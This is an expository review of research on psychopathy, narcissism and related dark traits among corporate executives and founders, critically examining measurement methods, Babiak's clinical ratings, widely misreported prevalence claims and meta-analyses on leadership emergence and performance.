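# Dark Personality Traits Among Corporate Executives and Technology Founders

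## The traits, how they are measured, and the question of selection

Dark personality traits are lasting dispositions to pursue one's own ends at other people's expense. The three that psychologists most often study together are psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the dark triad in 2002. Later researchers added sadism and called the four traits the dark tetrad. Psychologists and management scholars have asked whether chief executives and company founders have more of these traits than other people do, because the decisions executives and founders make affect many people's jobs and savings. A few executives and founders now control the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

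### Four traits and what they share

The traits in the triad come from separate lines of research. According to *The Indirect Relationship Between Religious Practices and Egoism at Work*, a study of Polish employees, Richard Christie and Florence Geis described Machiavellianism in a 1970 book, Raskin and Hall presented a narcissism questionnaire in 1979, and Robert Hare proposed criteria for psychopathy in 1980.

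Psychopathy means callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, and in most definitions impulsive or antisocial conduct as well, though these need not occur together. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes*, a paper on the common core of the dark traits, separates meanness (lack of empathy, disdain for close ties, exploitation of others) from disinhibition (poor planning, weak control of urges, insistence on immediate reward) and treats only meanness as socially aversive in itself. The distinction matters for executives because someone who cannot plan or wait will probably not get through twenty years of promotions, while someone who is cold but disciplined might. A scale that adds meanness and disinhibition together can give that cold, disciplined manager an unremarkable score.

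Grandiose narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with entitlement and a need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others for gain. *The Dark Tetrad*, an analysis of personality profiles, lists flattery as one of its signs. Sadism is enjoyment of other people's physical or psychological suffering. Researchers have had trouble telling it apart from psychopathy. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, describes a study in which large community samples completed several questionnaires on both traits. A model with one underlying trait fitted the answers practically as well as a model with two, and the researchers chose the one-trait model.

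The dark traits all overlap in this way. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) proposes that they arise from a single disposition, the Dark Factor or D. A person high in D maximises their own gain while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. The gain can be money, status or a feeling of superiority. The beliefs can be that one is entitled to more, that the world is a competitive jungle, or that stupid people deserve exploitation. D is modelled on the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

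On this account, the separate traits are different versions of D. A manager who closes a profitable office to raise his bonus may hardly notice the staff's distress if he is mainly psychopathic. If he is mainly Machiavellian, he notices it but does not care, and if he is sadistic, it is part of the reward. Some features of the traits are not part of D, such as narcissism's outgoing ambition and psychopathy's disinhibition.

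The statistical support for D as a common core of the dark traits is strong. Moshagen and colleagues analysed answers from 77,218 visitors to a website, each of whom rated a random subset of 118 statements covering twelve dark traits. D accounted for 78% of the variation that the statements had in common, and for 92% among the psychopathy statements. But some of this unity comes from how the team selected the statements. They had dropped those that related only weakly to the rest, including several about disinhibition, and had chosen narcissism statements mainly from the trait's antagonistic side. The visitors had also come because of media coverage of D, so they were not a representative sample of the general public.

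Other psychologists accept the overlap but name the core differently. *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness* lists callousness, deficits of empathy, low Agreeableness and low Honesty-Humility (a broad trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty) as candidates. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, a paper on a workplace test, notes that some researchers think low Agreeableness or low Honesty-Humility explains the core better than D does. Whichever name is used, a researcher who measures only narcissism in a group of chief executives will also pick up some psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and cannot easily tell which trait accounts for the results.

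### A high score is not a diagnosis

All these traits are continuous, like height. Most people have some of each, few have very much, and any line between "narcissists" and everyone else is a convention. A diagnosis requires more than a high score. To diagnose narcissistic personality disorder, a clinician has to find an enduring pattern that appears across many situations and causes distress or impairs the person's life. The main American diagnostic manual does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder; the nearest entry is antisocial personality disorder.

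Traits and disorders are nevertheless related. Hilbig et al. (2020) found a strong correspondence between dark traits and socially aversive psychopathology when they examined the traits' common core. In practice, a disorder differs from a trait in involving impairment, which trait questionnaires do not assess. A founder can have a very high narcissism score, a thriving company and no disorder. A survey in which executives score higher on average than the public therefore does not show how many of them have a disorder, a point press reports often miss.

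### Overconfidence is a different kind of thing

Overconfidence is confidence beyond what the facts warrant. It is an error of judgment that even a kind and scrupulous person can make regularly. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that researchers had used the word for three different errors, which they illustrate with a quiz. The first is overestimation, as when a student thinks he got five of ten questions right but got three. When the belief is about a future outcome, such as a product's success, this error is usually called overoptimism. The second is overplacement, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. The third is overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer to a question, such as the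 length of the Nile. Fewer than half of these ranges contain the answer.

A trait should show itself in roughly the same direction from one task to the next, but overestimation and overplacement both reverse with difficulty. On hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the reverse happens. Moore and Healy explain this by imperfect information. Someone who has just taken a quiz is unsure of her own score and even less sure of everyone else's, so she adjusts both guesses toward what she expected beforehand, and adjusts the guess about others more. If she expected scores of 5 out of 10 but the quiz was easy and everyone scored 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others. She would then have underestimated her score and overplaced herself without any vanity. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, participants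 gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student on a quiz about the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon.

Starting a company is more like the Amazon quiz than the easy one. If the theory carries over, founders should overrate their chances of success but not necessarily think themselves better than rival founders, and evidence that an executive makes one error is not evidence that they make the others.

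Psychologists disagree about how far overconfidence is a stable trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, gave 381 baseball fans three tasks: predicting games, solving visual puzzles and guessing people's weights from photographs. Fans' overestimation on one task only weakly predicted their overestimation on another (an average correlation of 0.12, on a scale explained below), and the same was true of overplacement (0.10). Overprecision was more consistent, at 0.68, but later experiments by the team found little agreement between different ways of measuring precision, so part of that correlation may come from fans filling in the same chart in the same way each time. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. Using the methods of personality research, they find a stable "core overconfidence"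 that underlies all three errors and correlates with narcissism.

The findings differ less than the conclusions. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations between single measures tend to be modest. Weak signals from many tasks can still produce a stable average, just as a batting average is more stable than a player's results in a single game. So narcissistic executives are probably more overconfident than others on the whole, but one reckless forecast or failed acquisition is poor evidence that the person behind it is a narcissist.

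### Five ways to measure a trait, and how each goes wrong

The standard clinical instrument for psychopathy is Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and rates 20 items, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, as 0, 1 or 2. Totals range from 0 to 40, and researchers usually take 30 as the threshold. The records help the assessor detect lies told in the interview. But Hare developed the checklist largely with prisoners, and some items concern criminal history, so a ruthless executive with a clean record scores lower on those items. The result also depends on the assessor's judgment and on whether the records are informative.

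Self-report questionnaires are far cheaper, and most of the research uses them. A typical item from the Narcissistic Personality Inventory asks people to choose between liking to be the center of attention and feeling uncomfortable there. Anyone applying for a senior job can see which answer looks better, and a manipulative applicant has both a motive to fake it and practice at deceiving people. Scores can also be wrong because some people agree with whatever they read. Only 10 of the 93 statements that Moshagen and colleagues had used in earlier work were worded so that agreement lowered the score, so people who habitually agreed got high scores for dark traits. They reworded many items, and their final questionnaire has 35 statements worded in each direction.

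Ratings by others avoid the self-serving answers people give about themselves. A subordinate might rate how often a manager takes credit for other people's work, or a panel of historians might rate a dead president from his biography. The main error in these ratings is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences the answer to every particular question. Employees who have just lost their bonuses will tend to find their chief executive arrogant, dishonest and cold, while the same person may look bold and candid to shareholders in a good year.

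Chief executives rarely take psychological tests, so researchers have turned to unobtrusive measures, which infer a trait from public evidence about the person. One such measure is the size of the chief executive's photograph in the company's annual report, on the theory that a narcissist will want a large one. The size may instead reflect a designer's taste or the custom of the industry. Any such measure can capture something other than the trait, and without test results, researchers often have nothing to check it against.

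The last method is to observe what people do. Moshagen and colleagues gave participants a tedious search through lists of nonsense words and let them skip it if they tossed a coin twice in private and reported two heads. A quarter of honest people will toss two heads by chance, and the researchers cannot tell them from cheats. If 40% of a group report two heads, the best estimate is that 20% cheated and that half of those who skipped the task were honest. The team could correct for this across the whole group, but not for any one person. To measure sadism, they used a separate task in which participants could give up real money to leave a stranger with less. How well behaviour in an online study with small stakes predicts behaviour in a takeover battle is an open question.

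### Correlations, standard deviations and meta-analyses

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in this field, leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around a group's average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, and about 2.3% score more than two above it. A small shift in the average has a larger relative effect on the number of people with extreme scores than on the number near the middle. If executives averaged half a standard deviation above the public, with the same spread, the two groups would still mostly overlap,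 but 6.7% of executives would score above the level that 2.3% of the public exceed.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling reduces random error but does not correct errors that all the studies share, such as faked questionnaire answers. It can also exaggerate an effect if researchers leave null results unpublished.

### Four reasons why a group might differ

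If a good study finds that chief executives are more narcissistic than the public, the difference could have several causes. Narcissistic people may seek the job more often, boards and investors may favor them among the candidates, or they may stay longer once appointed. The job may also make people more narcissistic, since someone whom nobody has contradicted for ten years could well come to believe that others shouldn't contradict them.

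Modest differences at each stage of selection can compound. In a hypothetical population, one person in ten is highly narcissistic, such people are twice as likely as others to seek a top post, and narcissistic candidates are one and a half times as likely as others to be appointed. A quarter of appointees would then be highly narcissistic. If boards were instead half as likely to choose narcissistic candidates, the share would fall back to one in ten, and a survey of executives would show nothing unusual even though narcissism strongly affected both who applied and who was chosen. A single survey of people already in office therefore cannot separate the four explanations. Researchers have to compare applicants with people who never applied, appointees with rejected candidates, and those who left with those who stayed. To detect the effects of power, they also need scores for the same people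 before and after they gained it.

Politics and business may differ most in how people are chosen and removed. A would-be prime minister in a parliamentary democracy usually needs the support of a local party, then colleagues in parliament, then voters, and can lose office if enough of them withdraw it. Each point at which someone can refuse or withdraw consent is a gate. The coalition filter is the screening that occurs when a person needs the continuing consent of many others to gain power. The hypothesis is that people who lie to their allies and exploit them will run out of allies, though charm and flattery may also help a manipulator pass the gates. A founder can face fewer gates. Investors, employees and customers can all refuse to support a founder at the start, but one who holds most of the votes in the company has founder control, and the other owners cannot outvote him, whatever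 they later learn about him.

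## Clinical ratings of psychopathy among executives

Psychologists have rarely used the PCL-R on people in business, because the companies that could provide the interviews and records worry about privacy law, lawsuits and embarrassment. Paul Babiak had access because he was already consulting for seven US companies. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports his assessments of 203 staff at these companies.

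The companies had between 150 and more than 40,000 employees. They had chosen the 203 participants for management development programs, which train people a company thinks are worth promoting. Of these, 42 were supervisors or managers, 41 were directors, 51 were vice presidents and 3 held other management posts. Only 21, about one in ten, were chief executives, presidents or division presidents. The other 45 were salespeople, specialists and other staff who supervised nobody.

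Babiak met each person, watched them work with their teams, talked to their bosses, peers and subordinates, and read their files, which included background checks and old job applications. In some cases he gathered this material over two years. He left out two of the checklist's 20 items, on breaking the terms of a release from prison and on committing many kinds of crime, because they did not apply. He then scaled up the total from the other 18 items to the usual 40-point scale.

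### Eight high scorers and a low average

Most of the 203 people had almost no psychopathic traits. Four in five scored between 0 and 3, and the average was 3.64, compared with about 22 for male offenders. But eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more, the usual research threshold for psychopathy, and one scored 34. Those eight account for about a third of all the points in the sample, and without them the average would have been roughly 2.5.

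Nobody had given the full checklist to a large sample of the general public, so Babiak and colleagues multiplied the managers' scores by 0.6 to convert them to the scale of a shorter screening version, which runs from 0 to 24. The managers averaged 2.17, slightly below the 2.67 of a community sample of American adults, but a larger share of them had high scores. A score of 13 indicates possible psychopathy, and 5.9% of the managers reached that level, compared with 1.2% of the community sample. The paper reports that 3% of the managers and 0.2% of the community sample reached 18, the equivalent of 30 on the full checklist.

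The 3% figure does not match the 3.9% figure, and the paper does not explain the difference. A score of 30 converts to exactly 18, so all eight high scorers should meet the cutoff, but 3% of 203 is six people. In the community sample of 514, 0.2% is one person. The contrast between managers and the public is therefore based on six or eight managers and one member of the public.

The difference between the two rates is probably not due to chance alone. If the 203 were a random sample from a larger population of managers, eight high scorers would give a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 7.6% for the true rate. One person in 514 gives an interval of about 0.03% to 1.1%, which does not overlap with the first. However, these intervals account only for random sampling error, and the study has other problems.

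The paper contains little evidence about chief executives. It gives the ranks of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more: two vice presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one person in another management post. None of the seven ran a company or a division. Even if the other two didn't either, the sample included only 21 people who did, so the true rate of such scores among heads of companies and divisions could be as high as 15%.

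Across the whole sample, psychopathy scores were unrelated to rank (a correlation of 0.02) or to whether the company had identified someone as a future leader. *Workplace psychopathy* (Fradera, 2013), a digest of a research review, reports that high scorers tended to hold higher positions, but Babiak's figures do not support this. Nor do they support the paper's own closing prediction that "sour cream will continue to rise to the top." They do show that very high scores had not prevented some people from becoming vice presidents and directors.

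Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring applied the PCL-R to six chief executives from companies at the center of famous scandals, in a study described in WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite*. Courts had convicted five of the six. All six scored above the population average, but none reached the threshold for psychopathy. The researchers found no sign of "dark" behaviour in their childhood or adolescence, which will have lowered their scores on the checklist's items about early misconduct. A sample of six people chosen for their scandals can't show how common psychopathy is among chief executives, but it suggests that a person can preside over an enormous fraud without meeting the clinical definition of a psychopath.

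### Good presenters and bad colleagues

For 130 to 140 of Babiak's participants, the companies also had performance appraisals and anonymous ratings by five to ten colleagues. People with higher psychopathy scores got somewhat better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27). They got much worse ratings as team players (−0.71) and for management style (−0.49), and worse performance appraisals (−0.41). Babiak and colleagues conclude that people with many psychopathic traits present themselves well enough to obscure poor work. Some companies regarded high scorers as future leaders despite bad appraisals.

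The favorable findings are weaker than they look. The correlations are based on rank order, and four in five participants scored between 0 and 3, so much of the ranking separates people with no psychopathic traits from people with hardly any. The nine participants who scored 25 or more were rated higher than the rest only on communication, and lower on every other measure, including creativity and strategic thinking.

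The strong link with teamwork (−0.71) has a different weakness, because it may partly reflect the same opinions counted twice. The companies collected the colleagues' ratings separately, but Babiak had also talked to bosses, peers and subordinates before he scored anyone. If a manager's staff told Babiak that she took credit for their work, the complaint could raise her psychopathy score, and the same staff could then rate her poorly as a team player.

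Babiak was also the only rater. He discussed some scores with Hare, but nobody scored the participants a second time, so there is no way to tell whether another assessor would have found the same eight people. According to the paper, the checklist items agreed very closely with one another. This could be because the instrument worked well, but a halo effect in Babiak's ratings would also produce close agreement.

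Finally, the sample was not random. The companies had hired a consultant, in some cases to help teams whose morale was falling, and knew he was interested in problem employees. A firm with a ruthless vice president may be more likely to hire such a consultant, which would raise the rate of psychopathy in the sample. On the other hand, firms probably do not nominate their most obvious troublemakers for management training, which would lower it. Hare has objected to overgeneralizing his results. Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath* looked into a claim that a tenth of Wall Street employees were clinical psychopaths, which supposedly came from one of Hare's studies. That study's sample of corporate professionals did not represent Wall Street.

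### How common psychopathy is among everyone else

Judging whether 3.9% is high requires a rate for the general population, and estimates of that rate vary enormously with the test. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults, none from prisons or clinics.

| Samples | Estimated rate of psychopathy | 95% interval |
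|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| PCL-R or one of its versions | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0% to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Workers in organizations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |

Babiak's managers had a slightly lower rate of psychopathy than the public when compared with the overall figure, but about three times the public's rate when compared with the PCL-R figure (3.9% against 1.2%). The PCL-R figure is the better comparison because it comes from the same family of instruments. However, the pooled sample behind it includes Babiak's 203 managers, so the comparison is partly between the managers and themselves.

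Much of the variation in the table comes from researchers using different cutoffs for psychopathy. Two of the studies counted students as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on at least 8 of 16 questionnaire statements. That is far easier than scoring 30 out of 40 on the PCL-R, which is rated by an assessor who has read the person's file. Neither cutoff is obviously correct, since the PCL-R's items on crime could make it miss people whom a questionnaire identifies. Different instruments also tended to be used on different kinds of people, and once Sanz-García and colleagues controlled for the type of sample, the difference between instruments fell just short of statistical significance. In a later study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues applied six definitions to the same 682 people and found low rates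 with all of them.

Men made up 78% of Babiak's managers but only 38% of the community sample. In their review, Sanz-García and colleagues estimate that psychopathy is more than twice as common among men as among women (7.9% against 2.9%). A difference of that size would raise the managers' expected rate by a factor of about 1.4, which is worth correcting for but far too small to explain the difference between 0.2% and 3%. Within Babiak's sample, men and women scored about the same.

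The 12.9% figure for workers in organizations comes from only three samples, one of which is Babiak's, so it is not fully independent evidence that business attracts psychopaths. Another sample consists of 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them in low-level jobs. The third consists of 261 purchasing and supply professionals and is the source of the best-known statistic in the field.

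### Managers and Broadmoor patients

The psychologist Katarina Fritzon co-wrote the studies behind three claims about bosses that newspapers have repeated for years. The earliest is that executives are more disordered than criminals. For *Disordered personalities at work*, Board and Fritzon (2005) used business contacts to recruit 39 male senior managers and chief executives in Britain. Another 12 agreed to take part but never did. The managers filled in a true-or-false questionnaire with scales for eleven personality disorders. Board and Fritzon compared the managers' average scores with those of 1,085 current and former patients of Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and 475 patients from an earlier psychiatric study.

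According to Mind Hacks' summary, *Successful psychopaths at work* (2005), the managers scored higher than the Broadmoor patients on the histrionic (attention-seeking), narcissistic and compulsive scales, and lower on the antisocial, borderline and paranoid scales. The NZ Herald wrote that "many bosses are psychopaths."

None of the eleven scales measured psychopathy. Board and Fritzon argued that some of them captured its emotional traits, such as superficial charm and lack of empathy. But according to the review that Fradera summarises, the scales were built to measure other traits, and researchers had not validated the questionnaire well. Among the managers, answers to the compulsive items did not agree closely with one another.

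The comparison group is a bigger problem. Board and Fritzon had no sample of ordinary working men, so their results cannot show that managers differ from the public. Many of the Broadmoor patients were there because of serious mental illness, and a sociable, self-assured person in any job would probably outscore them on a scale for histrionic traits.

### "One in five chief executives"

In September 2016 Nathan Brooks, Fritzon's doctoral student, presented research at a congress in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's press release, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reported that 21% of 261 professionals in supply chain management had "clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits." It put the rate in the upper levels of business at between 3% and 21%.

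Journalists almost immediately began describing the 261 survey participants as executives. HR Grapevine's *1 in 5 CEOs are psychopaths, claims report* (2016) referred to chief executives in its headline but supply chain professionals in its text. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* called them senior American executives. Sanz-García and colleagues list them as members of an Australian organization, aged 27 to 75, while Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*, on a trade website, describes a global survey in which 55 of the 261 scored high. The accounts disagree about where the participants worked, but the survey was of procurement staff rather than company leaders.

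No clinician assessed the supply chain professionals either. They completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, a self-report questionnaire, and the researchers counted anyone with a T score of 65 or more as a psychopath. T scores are scaled so that a reference group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, which puts 65 one and a half standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of the reference group would also score that high, so the 21% found among the professionals is about three times the ordinary rate. Reporters got a factor of twenty by comparing the 21% with the 1% usually quoted for the general public, but that 1% is close to the estimate from a different test, the PCL-R. The comparison with prisoners has the same flaw, because researchers nearly always assess prisoners with the PCL-R.

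The supply chain professionals were only part of the research. The Independent reported Brooks as saying that the team had looked at around 1,000 people and that the supply chain study was "the most interesting." Its striking result about one occupation was treated as a finding about business as a whole.

The retraction that critics sometimes cite to dismiss the claim has no bearing on the 21% figure, because it involved a different publication. According to Retraction Watch (2018), the journal *Crime Psychology Review* withdrew a review article by Fritzon and Brooks in June 2017, after a complaint from another university. Fritzon had paraphrased sentences about an existing theory from a different student's dissertation, which she said she had mistaken for a draft by Brooks. She said that Brooks had done nothing wrong. Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues published the survey separately in *Problem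 personalities in the workplace* (2017), a book chapter about a new screening questionnaire for employers. The claim about "one in five chief executives" is doubtful because of the survey's sample and cutoff.

### The 12% figure

Simon Croom, a professor of supply chain management who had worked with Fritzon and Brooks on the 2016 research, gave a different figure in a *Fortune* commentary, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (Croom, 2021). In the text he makes a milder claim than the headline, that 12% of senior leaders display "a range of psychopathic traits." He says this makes psychopathy up to 12 times more common among them than in the general population.

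Croom does not name the study behind his 12% figure. The most likely source is *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021), which covers two samples of executives, one of them only procurement executives. Its abstract reports more psychopathic traits than earlier corporate studies had found but gives no percentage. To get "12 times," Croom must have divided 12% by a population rate of 1%. If his 12% came from a questionnaire, as the team's earlier 21% did, it would be fairer to compare it with the 5.4% that Sanz-García and colleagues found with instruments other than the PCL-R. Senior leaders would then have a little over twice the usual rate, which would still be a real difference if the executives in the two samples resemble executives elsewhere.

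Croom and colleagues also report that psychopathy was related to seniority, but Babiak found no relationship. Neither team sampled executives at random or followed anyone through a career, so these two studies cannot settle whether psychopathic people rise further. According to Iowa State University (2018), researchers who pooled a larger body of work on psychopathy and leadership found only a weak link and called headlines about psychopathic chief executives overblown.

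## Surveys of who rises to leadership

Few executives have had a clinical assessment, but thousands of students, managers and other employees have filled in personality questionnaires, and researchers can check which of them became leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is the meta-analysis behind the weak link that Iowa State University reported. It pools 92 samples and distinguishes leader emergence, which is whether a person comes to hold a leading role or be seen as a leader, from leader effectiveness, which is how well the person performs in that role.

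People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective afterwards. They did moderately worse at transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop. Peter Harms told Medical News Today that psychopathic tendencies in leaders had no relation to a company's profits, but that subordinates would hate such leaders.

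Among men, psychopathic tendencies correlated weakly and positively with both leadership emergence and effectiveness, while among women they had almost no relation to emergence and correlated negatively with effectiveness. Most chief executives are men, so the results for men are more relevant here, and an average across both sexes probably understates the link with emergence.

In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms attribute the difference to a double standard, in which people reward men for behaviour they punish in women. That may be right, but the correlations don't establish it, because a man and a woman with the same psychopathy score may behave differently at work. A fair test would need raters to judge a man and a woman who had done the same thing.

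Landay and Harms also conclude that the people who choose leaders are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. Even a weak positive correlation supports this, because effective screening would make the correlation negative. Marcus Credé, the third member of the team, emphasized a different point, telling Iowa State University that nothing suggests "every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths." But most executive suites could have no psychopaths even if psychopaths were several times as common among executives as among the public.

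### Narcissism, extraversion and first impressions

Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, did the same kind of analysis for narcissism. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism correlated 0.12 with leader emergence before an upward adjustment for imprecise tests and ratings, and 0.16 after it. Many of these studies used a leaderless group discussion, in which researchers give a few people a problem to solve without appointing a leader, then ask who led the discussion.

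Narcissists do well in such a setting because they are confident, funny and well dressed, and the others have not had time to learn more about them. Grijalva and colleagues describe an earlier study by Paulhus in which the same groups met over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining, but by the end they called them hostile, arrogant and cold. The pooled correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence was also higher when raters had known the person for less than a week (0.18) than when they had known them longer (0.09), though only five samples contributed to the lower figure and the margins of error overlap.

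Narcissism had almost no correlation with leadership effectiveness (0.03, from 32 samples of employed adults), except when people rated their own effectiveness (0.29). The correlation was 0.04 for supervisors' ratings and 0.02 for peers', and slightly higher for subordinates', at 0.12.

Extraversion accounts for the link between narcissism and leadership emergence. Extraverts are sociable, assertive and energetic, and other people tend to see them as leaders. Narcissism correlates 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates 0.33 with emergence. If narcissism mattered only because narcissists tend to be extraverted, its expected correlation with emergence would be 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18. The actual correlation was 0.16, so extraversion alone is enough to explain it. When Grijalva and colleagues controlled for extraversion, the effect of narcissism fell to −0.03.

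This explains why narcissists become leaders, but it does not make leaders any less narcissistic. A group that picks its most outgoing member will pick narcissists more often than chance, whether or not anyone is attracted by their entitlement. The original correlation is therefore the right one for judging how narcissistic leaders are, while the adjusted one is for predicting whether a quiet narcissist would be chosen over an equally quiet rival.

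Grijalva and colleagues also suspected that moderate narcissism might be best for performance, and tested this on 1,713 working adults whose supervisors had rated them as leaders. The adults worked at six American organizations, including a bank and a postal service. On average, ratings followed an inverted U, peaking at moderate narcissism. Their explanation is that even mild narcissists agree with statements such as "I have a natural talent for influencing people," which describes a useful kind of confidence, while only strong narcissists admit to showing off whenever they can. But the curve was significant in just two of the six organizations, and on average it explained well under 1% of the differences in ratings. Landay and colleagues found similarly small curves for psychopathy. Landay and Harms suggest that a little psychopathic boldness helps a leader make hard decisions, although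 people can be bold without being callous.

### Fourteen years of careers

Most studies of leaders measure personality only after people have reached their positions, when power may already have changed them. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, avoided this problem by following students into their careers. Between 1999 and 2008, students at three American universities completed a standard personality questionnaire for extra course credit. In 2018 the researchers wrote to them and asked how much power they had at work. On average 14 years had passed, and the former students were about 38.

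The trait of interest was disagreeableness, or low agreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. It is one candidate for the core of the dark traits. *Relationship Between Leadership, Personality, and the Dark Triad in Workplace*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that narcissists and Machiavellians both tend to score low on agreeableness.

Anderson and colleagues measured power by asking participants to rate their influence over important decisions and their ability to reward or punish subordinates, and to report their level in the hierarchy, which the researchers divided by the number of levels in the organization. Among 457 participants, disagreeable students had gained no significant advantage in power (an effect of 0.045 on the scale of a correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.14). Extraverted students had gained an advantage (0.25). Moderately disagreeable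 people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. Disagreeableness did not help more in organizations with an aggressive, selfish culture, and it did not help men more than women.

Disagreeable people may exaggerate or misjudge their own power, so in a second study of 214 other alumni, Anderson and colleagues also asked two to four coworkers of each participant to rate that person's power. The coworkers' ratings largely agreed with the participants' own, and the results were much the same, at 0.02 for disagreeableness and 0.24 for extraversion. However, participants supplied the coworkers' addresses and may have left out colleagues who disliked them.

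The coworkers' answers also suggest why disagreeableness made no difference. Four kinds of behaviour correlated with power: intimidating people (0.21), treating them considerately and generously (0.36), being good at the job (0.45) and building alliances with influential people (0.49). People who had been disagreeable as students intimidated their colleagues more and treated them less generously. In the researchers' statistical model, someone one standard deviation more disagreeable than average gained about 0.11 standard deviations of power through intimidation and lost about 0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two effects largely offset each other.

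This explanation is less certain than the finding itself. Anderson and colleagues measured behavior and power at the same time, so the model cannot show that intimidation produced power. People who already have power can intimidate others more safely and have more favors to give.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that power may cause the bad behaviour of some powerful people, but their own data offer little support for this. When they tested the participants' personalities again in 2018, those who were disagreeable by then had no more power than the rest. If power had made people disagreeable, the disagreeable participants should have had more of it. A middle manager's power at 38 may be too small to change anyone, in which case the idea remains untested for chief executives.

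Anderson and colleagues ruled out the popular belief that nastiness gives a large advantage, but not that it gives a small one, so their study does not contradict the slight advantage that Landay and colleagues found. Combining their two samples gives an estimated correlation of about 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11, which easily includes a weak positive link. They had planned the second study to detect a correlation of 0.20, and would have needed about 1,600 participants to detect one of 0.07 with the same reliability.

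The study fits the research on narcissism even better. Before adjustment for imprecise measurement, narcissism correlates 0.45 with extraversion, and Anderson and colleagues found that extraversion had an effect of 0.25 on power. If the disagreeable side of narcissism neither helps nor hurts, narcissism should correlate about 0.11 with power. Grijalva and colleagues found an unadjusted correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and emergence as a leader. The match is partly luck, since the two teams measured different outcomes, but it suggests that narcissists rise because they are outgoing and that their selfishness does little to stop them.

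### Career choice and job performance

Differences between leaders and the public could begin with career choice. Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* describes a study in which researchers from Singapore and the United States measured seven narrow dark traits in more than 600 American students, then asked them two weeks later what work interested them. Students with a cynical, Machiavellian view of human nature were more drawn to leadership, especially to roles based on persuasion and power. Narcissistic students were drawn to both influence and creative work.

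The headline fits psychopathy less well. Meanness, the cold and hostile part of the trait, was associated with an interest in technology and mechanical work, such as engineering and repair. Jonason, Wee and colleagues had earlier predicted in *Niche-specialization at work* that psychopathic people would prefer practical careers. Callous people who don't care for company may prefer machines. If so, they would be scarcer among applicants for general management than among engineers, and a technology company that promotes its engineers might draw its managers from a colder group than a retailer does. But nobody has shown that students' interests carry through to careers in this way.

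*Un(desirable) traits* (Holubova, 2026) compared the dark tetrad among students in different academic disciplines, but the results could reflect either the students' choice of subject or the subject's effect on them.

Recent comparisons of people already at work are often too small to be informative. *Manifestations of dark personality traits in work contexts*, a 2025 study in Spain and Chile, found no significant differences between professions in harshness, impulsivity or emotional coldness, only in people's opinion of their own leadership. But one of its six groups had 123 people and another had two. *The Dark Triad in Managers* (Tomilovskiy and Konovalova, 2026) found the strongest dark traits among managers at the highest level, but its sample was 30 managers across all levels. With 30 people, chance alone produces a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, about one time in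 ten.

There is much more evidence on job performance. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people. Those with more psychopathic traits performed their tasks substantially worse, helped their colleagues less and did more deliberate harm, such as neglecting their duties or bullying. An earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, had linked both psychopathy and Machiavellianism to poorer job performance, but Roth and Klehe describe the effects it found as weak by comparison.

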